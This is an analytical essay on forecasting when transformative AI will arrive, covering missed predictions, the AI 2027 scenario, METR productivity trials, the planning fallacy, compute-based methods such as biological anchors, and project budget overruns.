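Dario Amodei's best-known missed forecast came in March 2025, when he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which meant by September. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, put the true figures at about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. The models of the time weren't good enough, and companies don't adopt new tools that quickly. But by 2026 Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its engineers merged, so for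 Anthropic the forecast was perhaps a year early.

The record on AI Forecast Ledger is worse. By September 2026, the site had settled five predictions and found only one correct, the one about the olympiad gold medal. The four misses were Hinton's, Amodei's, Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions and grades them against a deadline, so its 20% hit rate doesn't show how accurate forecasts are in general, but it is a good reason not to accept an AI leader's deadline as stated.

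Todd's findings have limits too. They cover a short period of unusually fast progress, and Todd had already argued publicly that AGI might come by 2030. In a slower period, the superforecasters might have looked more accurate than the same leaders.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, contains enough dated figures to grade in detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of each measure with the scenario's. In February 2026, they estimated overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace by averaging across categories. The mean of the individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%.

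*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the project's estimate of the pace by August, with more data, as 70% to 90%. Dividing the scenario's predicted wait for an event by the pace gives a new date. An event that the scenario placed at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 28 months at 75% and arrive in August 2027. It would arrive in March 2027 at 90% and in October 2027 at 70%.

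The project graded its own forecasts, and the results differ greatly by measure. Public concern about AI has hardly risen, and the project calls its forecast of that concern its biggest error. China also doesn't seem to have merged its AI companies' efforts as the scenario described. But revenue is ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

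In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that METR's estimate of the AI speedup at Anthropic matched the scenario's prediction for five months later. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but most of their strongest evidence remains secret. Naam looked at everyday work inside OpenAI and judged AI to be far behind the scenario. The 70% to 90% grade is therefore a fair summary of the chosen measures, but much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to run a research laboratory.

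### From benchmarks to a transformed economy

Forecasts that AI would have little effect on the wider economy have held so far. Early in 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and most forecasters agreed. AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, even though AI companies' revenue has surged. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected them to reach $90 billion five months later. But $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of the US economy.

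Hinton's explanation of why his radiologist forecast was wrong helps show how AI can do well on tests without replacing workers. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he gave two reasons. When AI made scans cheaper to read, hospitals ordered more of them. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans, while most radiologists do much else.

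The Korea Times article argues more broadly that physical and organizational obstacles limit what intelligence can achieve. Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. This comparison is a good reason to expect delays between an invention and its effects. But Los Alamos's small share of the cost doesn't measure its importance, since the bomb couldn't have been built without its work.

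The success of the small-effects forecasts is also less impressive than it looks. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Forecasts of no change can be accurate for years before a large change occurs. Even if AI had a 10% chance each year of causing a large economic shock, two years would pass without one 81% of the time.

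The best short-range forecasters disagree about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between accuracy on the tournament's settled questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that AGI will exist by 2030, and domain experts gave 9%; the philosopher Nick Bostrom is to judge the outcome. The experts were less wrong about AI benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects.

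AI capability matters more than GDP for the window of unregulated development, so recent underestimates of AI progress count for more than AI's limited effect on the economy so far. How much more depends on what AGI still requires. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from steady work and money, which people forecast fairly well, from progress that needs new insights, whose timing hardly anyone can predict. Simon and Minsky were missing insights they didn't know they needed. Today's forecasters have trends to extend, and in mathematics AI has already produced results that most researchers thought were decades away, but forecasters can't tell from the trends whether something essential is still missing.

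There is therefore good reason to move the LEAP experts' conditional median of 2050 for AGI earlier, but no reliable way to decide how far. The panel seems to have assumed that time horizons double every 216 days, when the recent rate was every 129 days. If it misjudged the pace toward AGI by the same ratio, the 24-year wait would shrink to about 14 years, and the median would move to 2040. If its error were instead as large as the researchers' error about mathematics, where the forecast wait was 17 times too long, the median would move to late 2027. Because these corrections differ so much, it makes more sense to give the early years more probability than to settle on a new median.

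## Correcting researchers' estimates of their own schedules

People usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, whereas recent forecasts of AI as a whole have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Many of the dates that investors and ministers hear are one laboratory's schedule. Readers can correct such a schedule by checking how similar projects turned out, but the same correction doesn't work for forecasts of the whole field.

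### The planning fallacy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). They argued that planners concentrate on the details of their own project and neglect what they know about similar ones. Kahneman later called these two approaches the inside view and the outside view. Planners who take the inside view list a project's steps, estimate how long each will take and add up the times. Those who take the outside view look at how long comparable past projects (the reference class) took.

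Kahneman liked to illustrate this with a mistake of his own. In the 1970s he joined a team writing a textbook for Israeli schools, and its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months, but the book took eight years. After the team had guessed, Kahneman asked its curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, yet the expert's own guess, minutes earlier, had been in the same range as everyone else's.

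Adding up the time estimates for each step can give too short a schedule even when each estimate is reasonable. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to take 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could, but they took 56. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

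In further experiments, the three psychologists found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take but not how long other people's would. Remembering past projects didn't help much by itself. The bias disappeared only when people had to work out how their past experience applied to the current task.

### A trial in which developers misjudged their own speed

AI adds a source of error to laboratories' schedules, because managers now have to guess how much it will speed up their staff. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested such guesses for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI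 on each task.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it made them 19% slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the trial, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

These developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they misjudged how the new tool affected their work. Screen recordings show that they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. A manager who counts the faster coding but overlooks the time spent checking will make the same mistake.

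Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from the slowdown. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the AI models they used are now long out of date. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant wrote that a slowdown was plausible in early 2025 but much harder to believe with the models that came out a few months later. The more lasting result is the gap of about 40 percentage points between how much the developers believed AI had changed their speed and how much it actually had.

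### The follow-up and the staff surveys

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the newcomers. These are speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR doesn't trust these figures, partly because some developers chose not to take part. Of those who did, between 30% and 50% withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. And developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took.

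The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* adjusts for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favor AI. This raises the overall speedup from 6% to 20%. Missing participants could explain much of a modest underestimate, but hardly the difference between these results and what Anthropic staff reported.

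According to The Decoder, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, and their median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview quadrupled their output. By autumn, users of the company's best internal model were reporting 12x. The table lists these figures with the others, converted to speedups.

| Estimate | Period | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, measured | Early 2025 | 0.84x |
| First trial, developers' belief afterwards | Early 2025 | 1.25x |
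| Second trial, measured | Late 2025 | 1.04x to 1.22x |
| METR's survey of technical workers, value of work | Early 2026 | 1.4x to 2x |
| METR's survey of technical workers, speed | Early 2026 | 3x |
| Anthropic staff survey | March 2026 | 4x |
| Anthropic staff using the best internal model | Autumn 2026 | 12x |

Some of the difference is real, because the later models are much better. In a small randomized pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave everyone the same job, making a training script run faster, so that nobody could hold back tasks. People using Claude Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8x speedup between models doesn't directly measure the speedup over working without AI, but it suggests that a measurement from 2025 is a poor guide to late 2026.

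Much of the remaining error comes from how the question is worded. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both the speed and the value of their work, because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. METR also examined seven people who had given at least two answers of 10x or more for value. It could see the finished work in two of these cases, and concluded that both people had overstated the gain.

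Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat below 4x. Its system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, also reports that staff credited the model with several major research contributions in its first weeks. When Anthropic checked, each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

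In Redwood Research's critique of the survey, the author guessed that AI was really as useful to Anthropic as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast. If the author came to believe the figure was 4x, the expected wait for the Automated Coder would fall from four years to about 1.3.

A laboratory that believes the higher figure will also promise too much. Suppose its two-year plan includes a year of engineering, which managers estimated by dividing four years of work by four. If AI only doubles the engineers' speed, the engineering will take two years and the whole plan three, a 50% overrun even if everything else stays on schedule.

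### Other reasons why announced dates come early

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Hastings-Woodhouse points out in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that many of those closest to frontier AI expect AGI before 2030, while surveys of a wider range of experts give later dates. This selection could explain the gap, but so could insiders' better information. A useful test would be to ask a company's lawyers or security staff when they expect AGI, since they may have seen the same models but joined for other reasons.

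Fundraising and hiring can favor early dates even if everyone is honest. For example, four founders might want to build the same system, which will take four years. Their sincere estimates are two, three, five and six years, so the average is right. An investor backs the founder who says two, and the project takes twice as long as estimated. The best recruits may choose the same founder, and the public then hears mostly from the one who got the money.

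Companies sometimes have a reason to give a cautious figure instead. Anthropic's safety policy treats AI doubling the pace of AI progress as a threshold for concern, and the Mythos Preview system card put the overall speedup below 2x. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by November, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. It therefore helps to check whether a company's estimate comes from a pitch to investors or a safety document.

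Forecasters who know each other also tend to make the same errors. They read the same posts, argue over the same graphs and adjust their numbers after hearing each other's. If n forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.6, the average of ten forecasters is about as reliable as that of 1.6 independent ones. Critics often accuse people who predict short timelines of repeating one another, but skeptics who know each other can have the same problem.

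Finally, planners can't schedule steps that nobody has thought of. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI would improve after automating research left out the time needed to retrain a system with each new method. The forecasters had worked on the problem for years and still missed an ordinary part of building AI. Unforeseen steps nearly always make a project take longer, although other surprises can shorten it.

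### Pressures toward late dates

Researchers who predict a very early date risk looking foolish, and everyone will know within a few years if they were wrong. Being wrong about a conventional date is less embarrassing because many colleagues will have made the same mistake. This encourages researchers to shift their forecasts toward what their colleagues think.

People who have learned to distrust big claims may also be too skeptical. METR's staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group in its survey. METR leans toward thinking its staff were more accurate because they knew about the 2025 trial, but it admits they may have given that trial too much weight. According to Zvi, METR's team didn't expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR then estimated that the company's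 pace had roughly doubled.

People also tend to underestimate exponential growth when they judge it by intuition. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked people to continue a rapidly growing series of numbers by eye. It wasn't unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value.

The same mistake would produce an enormous error in forecasts of AI progress. If the 80% time horizon is 3.1 hours and has doubled steadily every 129 days, it was 1.55 hours 129 days earlier. Someone who expects it to keep growing by 1.55 hours every 129 days will conclude that AI needs about 37 years to reach tasks of one working month, but if the doubling continues, AI will need about two years.

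A researcher can easily have both biases at once, expecting their own laboratory to finish sooner than it will and the rest of the world to finish later than it will.

### Correcting a two-year plan

The outside view can be turned into a procedure with four steps.

1. Pick a reference class. The laboratory's own earlier projects are best if there are enough of them, followed by similar projects elsewhere. Include the ones that people abandoned, since leaving them out makes the record look better than it was. If two reasonable classes give very different answers, treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.
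2. Find the distribution of overruns, meaning how much longer each project took than its planners had said at the same stage. An average isn't enough, because it hides the chance of an early finish. For public statements by AI company leaders, Todd's comparison implies typical overruns of 0% to 200% on six-month forecasts.
3. Apply the overruns to the time remaining. If a two-year project has one year left and is on schedule, a 50% overrun adds six months. Adding a full year would charge the project for delays on work that it has already finished.
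4. Widen the interval. No past project is a close match for building transformative AI, so allow some chance of results outside anything in the reference class, at both ends.

Suppose a laboratory begins a two-year plan in December 2026, and that a quarter of comparable projects finished on time, half ran over by 50% and a quarter by 100%. These shares are invented for the example. The last column moves some probability to outcomes that the reference class doesn't contain.

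| Outcome | Finish | Reference class | After widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter faster than planned | June 2028 | 0% | 10% |
| No overrun | December 2028 | 25% | 15% |
| 50% overrun | December 2029 | 50% | 35% |
| 100% overrun | December 2030 | 25% | 20% |
| Later still, or never | – | 0% | 20% |

The median moves from the planned date of December 2028 to December 2029, and widening the range of possible dates doesn't change it. The laboratory still has a one-in-four chance of finishing by its original deadline. A regulator who replaces "two years" with "three years" and ignores that chance makes the estimate worse for planning.

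The distribution should also change as time passes. If the laboratory reaches January 2029 without finishing, the outcomes in the first two rows are no longer possible, and the other three rows make up 75% of the original probability. The laboratory's chance of finishing by the end of 2029 is then 35 ÷ 75, or 47%. By this estimate it is more likely than not to need over a year, though managers in that position often say they need only a few more months.

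The same correction can be applied to OpenAI's target. The Indian Express reports that the company aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months away. If the work takes 50% longer than that, it would finish in October 2028, and if it takes twice as long, in June 2029.

Using past overruns to correct a schedule counts the same delay twice if managers have already added a safety margin and the overruns come from plans without one. Similarly, shortening the corrected estimate because AI will speed up the work counts that speedup twice if the original plan already assumed it.

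### One laboratory and the whole field

A planning correction applies to a particular team's own plan, but the window depends on whichever team finishes first, and that team's project is likely to have gone unusually well.

Suppose five laboratories start the same two-year plan, each with the widened probabilities in the table. If their chances are independent, this is how one of them compares with the group:

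| Finished by | One particular laboratory | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 10% | 1 − 0.90⁵ = 41% |
| December 2028 | 25% | 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% |
| December 2029 | 60% | 1 − 0.40⁵ = 99% |

Each laboratory's median completion date is December 2029, a year behind schedule. The median date for the first success is December 2028, so the field as a whole is on time even though most laboratories overrun. Moving the field's date back by a year because "these projects always run late" would make the forecast a year too late, since it would apply a typical laboratory's delay to the first one to succeed.

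The laboratories use similar methods and buy chips from the same few suppliers, so their chances of success are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared obstacle prevents all five from finishing by December 2028, and that otherwise each has a 50% chance. Each laboratory's overall probability is still 25%, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 76% to 48%. If a single shared problem alone determined whether each laboratory finished, all five would succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success would be 25%.

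A forecast for the field therefore needs its own reference class, the record of earlier forecasts about the field. Since 2022 those forecasts have mostly given dates that were too late, so the correction would usually make the date earlier, while the correction for a single laboratory makes its date later.

The same distinction applies to news of a delay at one company. If the company lost its best engineers to a competitor, the field's date may stay the same or even move earlier. If a training method that every company relies on has stopped working, all of their dates should move later.

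## Estimating the computing power, money and staff a project will need

A laboratory with a realistic schedule can still run out of money or computing power. To account for this limit, a forecaster using a resource-based method estimates how much computation it would take to train a system that reaches the milestone, then when a developer could afford it.

### The resource equation

The amount a developer can afford is the product of three things:

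affordable effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Forecasters count computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. They multiply what the developer will spend on one training run by the FLOP each dollar buys, and then by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much more each FLOP achieves than it did in a chosen base year. The milestone arrives when this product reaches the requirement, meaning the FLOP that the job would have taken with the base year's algorithms. Staff affect the estimate indirectly, because researchers raise algorithmic efficiency by finding better methods.

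The multiplication is easier in powers of ten because the exponents can be added. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a developer will pay $1 billion (10⁹ dollars) for a training run, and each dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency is measured relative to 2026, so it equals 1, and the developer can buy 10²⁷ FLOP (9 + 18 = 27). If the milestone requires 10³² FLOP, the gap is five powers of ten, or a factor of 100,000.

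At Genewein and colleagues' growth rates, spending rises 2.5-fold a year, computation per dollar 1.5-fold and efficiency threefold. These add 0.40, 0.18 and 0.48 powers of ten a year respectively, or about 1.05 in all, so the gap closes in 4.8 years.

| Change to the example | Milestone becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | Autumn 2031 |
| Requirement is 10²⁹ | Late 2028 |
| Requirement is 10³³ | Autumn 2032 |
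| Requirement is 10³⁵ | Mid-2034 |
| Spending stops growing at $10 billion | Early 2033 |
| Efficiency grows 1.3-fold a year | Spring 2034 |

A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only a year, but guesses about the requirement differ by much more than a factor of ten. Nobody has ever measured it, though forecasters can measure the three factors on the right of the equation.

### Biological anchors

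The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to "train" a brain. The answer depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI's guide to the report lists Cotra's central estimate for each definition of training, in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the weight she put on each.

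| Anchor | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
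| More than any of these | – | 10% |

"Horizon" here means how much experience the system needs before it is clear whether a change to it was an improvement. The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium from there to about 12 days, and the long from there to about 32 years. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty.

To work out when someone could afford these amounts, Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Cotra also assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. These assumptions gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

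*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, found that Cotra's inputs implied effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. About three-quarters of that gap, measured in powers of ten, comes from algorithms, which improved threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can't directly optimize for a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. She acknowledged in her report that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

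In a simple calculation, the error shifts the date by about ten years. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which is 11.5 powers of ten below the medium-horizon anchor. Growth of 3.6-fold a year closes that gap in about 2041, and growth of 10.7-fold closes it in about 2031. Cotra's own date was later than both, partly because her model let spending and prices level off. When one analyst put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up research, the result was 2030.

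In 2022 Cotra brought her median date for transformative AI forward to about 2040, mainly because she had decided that AI wouldn't need to automate all of science. If it automated AI research, the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, she said she expected AI research to be automated in the early 2030s.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar method in 1988 to forecast that supercomputers would match the brain's processing power by about 2010 and that human-level AI would follow. Supercomputers reached his threshold in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky points out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and chips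 use energy so differently that the comparison is useless, and he thinks the same is true of computation. The amount of computation an AI needs depends on how well its designers understand what they are doing. Since that understanding mostly grows, he expects such estimates to be too high.

Cotra's efficiency term did allow for growing understanding, but she set it too low, which is the direction Yudkowsky warned about. The retrospective defends the anchors by arguing that the extreme ones cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This shows that the forecast didn't depend on the extreme anchors, but nobody will know whether the central one is right until someone trains such a system. The AI Futures Model keeps the idea of effective compute but bases the requirement on what AI can already do, which at least lets forecasters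 revise it as new results come in.

### Multiplying a chain of probabilities

Another method lists the steps that must all succeed and multiplies their probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses ten steps, with each probability conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
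| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for a human's work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% |
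| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The pair acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". Small errors also compound. Moving each of their estimates halfway to 100% raises the final probability from 0.4% to 12%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, but people find that success hard to imagine. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research is easy, in which case each of five technical steps has a 90% chance of success. If it is hard, each has a 30% chance. Someone who considers the steps one at a time will give each 60% and get 0.6⁵, or 8%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵, or 30%, because success at the first step is evidence that research is easy. A chain of steps can also leave out alternative routes. For example, a company might get around slow learning by running many copies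 of a system and pooling what they learn.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered both objections and thought they had avoided them. For instance, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories far faster than today's world does. They also set an unusually high bar by requiring AI to do most human work, including physical work, at large scale. An estimate of the window of unregulated development should leave out the steps for robots, mass production and regulation, the last because that estimate counts regulation separately. Leaving them out raises the product of the probabilities only to about 2%.

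Most of the remaining pessimism comes from the 16% for running costs, which is based on another brain comparison. The pair estimated that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. A language model uses roughly two operations per active parameter to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second therefore uses about 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, well below the bottom of their range. If current systems can do hours of skilled work with so little computation, the range was probably too high, although AGI may need far more than these systems do.

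The list is still a useful reminder of what could go wrong. A 30% chance that war derails AI, mainly because most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, belongs in any forecast, whatever the other nine numbers are.

### Projects that needed far more than planned

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to study artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. They requested $13,500 and received $7,500. They expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and to improve themselves. They did not promise to build a thinking machine in one summer, though people often retell the story that way. Even the advance they expected was far too hopeful, because machines that could use language well were more than sixty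 years away.

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in the 1980s to give a computer common sense by having people write down what everyone knows. In 1986 he estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules. Thirty years later Cyc had roughly 25 million, a hundred times as many, and still couldn't reason like a person.

More recent founders have also bet on small teams. John Carmack, a well-known video game programmer, raised $20 million in 2022 for a start-up aiming at AGI. He argued that the code for AGI might be only tens of thousands of lines, which one person could write. He may well be right about the code, since the program that trains a large language model is already fairly short, but nearly all the expense comes from running it.

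OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on how its funding estimates changed. Its founders first planned to raise $100 million, according to OpenAI (2024). Elon Musk thought that would make them sound hopeless and urged them to announce $1 billion. OpenAI gave that figure in its founding announcement of December 2015 and said it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. By early 2017 its leaders had estimated how much computation AGI might need and concluded that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. Donors eventually gave the nonprofit about $135 million, less than a seventh of the $1 billion announced.

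OpenAI released this account while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it had a reason to stress how much money it needed. But its later spending supports the main point. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that the company's computing costs had risen from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026 (The Standard, *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*, 2026). That is about $137 million a day, which is roughly the total the donors gave.

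The $50 billion is more than it takes to build one system, because much of it pays for serving customers. The 2015 pledge wasn't an estimate of what AGI would cost. Still, the founders' estimate of the money they needed each year rose at least tenfold within about fifteen months, before they had built anything resembling AGI.

### Capabilities that came cheaper than expected

Other estimates have been too high. Yudkowsky recalls someone calculating in about 2006 that evolution had used around 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain, and concluding that AGI was far off. That conclusion assumed engineers would search as wastefully as evolution did. They have since used gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step in whatever direction reduces its errors and needs far less computation.

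Costs can also fall quickly once someone has shown that a capability is possible. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 dropped from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with leading American ones and put the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, but many investors had assumed that such a model required a much larger run.

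Leading developers' training costs keep rising despite efficiency gains, because they spend the savings on larger models. Efficiency gains help followers most. At the growth rates used above, the cost of training a system of fixed ability falls by a factor of 1.5 × 3, or 4.5, each year. A system that costs $1 billion to train at the end of 2026 would cost about $220 million a year later and $11 million after three years.

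Because costs are falling, we can also estimate how long a shortage of money will delay a project. A developer with a tenth of the money it needs can afford the project after waiting about 18 months, and one with a hundredth can afford it after about three years. A small team that badly underestimates its budget may therefore finish years late rather than decades late, provided that others publish their methods. The bigger problem for the team is that a richer company will probably have finished first.

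### Money, power and chips in late 2026

Investors now have to finance most of the growth in spending. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In February 2026 the company told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030. By July its projection had risen 43%, to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). A company that expects more customers will also plan to buy more computing, so this isn't a cost overrun in the usual sense. OpenAI expects its revenue to grow about tenfold, but it would still spend $278 billion more than it takes in (Shilov, 2026, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*).

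That money is harder to raise when share prices fall. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. OpenAI has been preparing to go public at a target valuation of $1 trillion. The $278 billion is 28% of that valuation, but would be 37% if the valuation fell as much as chip stocks did.

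Sarma and colleagues consider investment one of the more informative inputs to a forecast, because investors lose money if they are wrong. The autumn sell-off is therefore some evidence for later dates, but it is weak because investors were also worried about politics and about whether AI would earn enough, and because a system can be transformative without making money for investors. In the example at the start of this section, freezing spending at $10 billion per training run delayed the milestone by only about 16 months, because chips and algorithms kept improving.

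Power could be a tighter limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the power capacity of the largest data centers to grow about 17% a year through 2030. If chips do 1.4 times as much computation per watt each year, total computation grows about 1.6-fold a year. Computation for the largest training runs has been growing 3.6-fold a year, which can continue only if they use a larger share of the total each year. If the largest run used 1% of the total at the start, its successor would need all of it in just under six years. Capacity may grow faster than the panel expected, but computation for the largest runs can't keep growing so much faster than the total for long.

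Local opposition makes new data center sites harder to find. By CNBC's count, US voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Developers can still build in other towns or abroad, so for now the votes mostly add cost and months of delay.

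Chips are harder to replace than sites. One company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips in factories in Taiwan. A blockade or an invasion could stop much of the growth in computing power at once, and more money would not restore it quickly because a new factory takes years to build.

### Correcting a budget

Budgets need the same outside view as schedules. Flyvbjerg and Gardner (2023), in *How Big Things Get Done*, drew on a database of more than 16,000 large projects, of which only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule. Average cost overruns varied enormously by type:

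| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Buildings | 62% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% |
| Solar power | 1% |

Solar farms do well because builders install the same panel thousands of times and get better at it. A data center full of identical racks somewhat resembles a solar farm, while research on a new kind of AI is closer to an information technology project, or worse, so it makes sense to split an AI budget and correct the estimate for each part separately.

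Suppose a laboratory budgets $10 billion: $2 billion for buildings and power, $5 billion for chips at an agreed price, and $3 billion for research and software. Adding overruns of 62% for buildings and power and 73% for research and software raises the expected total to $13.4 billion, 34% over budget.

Some projects go much further over budget than the average. In the same database, 18% of information technology projects had extreme overruns, averaging 447%. If the research part of this budget overran by that much, it alone would cost $16.4 billion, and the whole project would cost about $25 billion. A laboratory with a 34% reserve would run out of money long before reaching that total.

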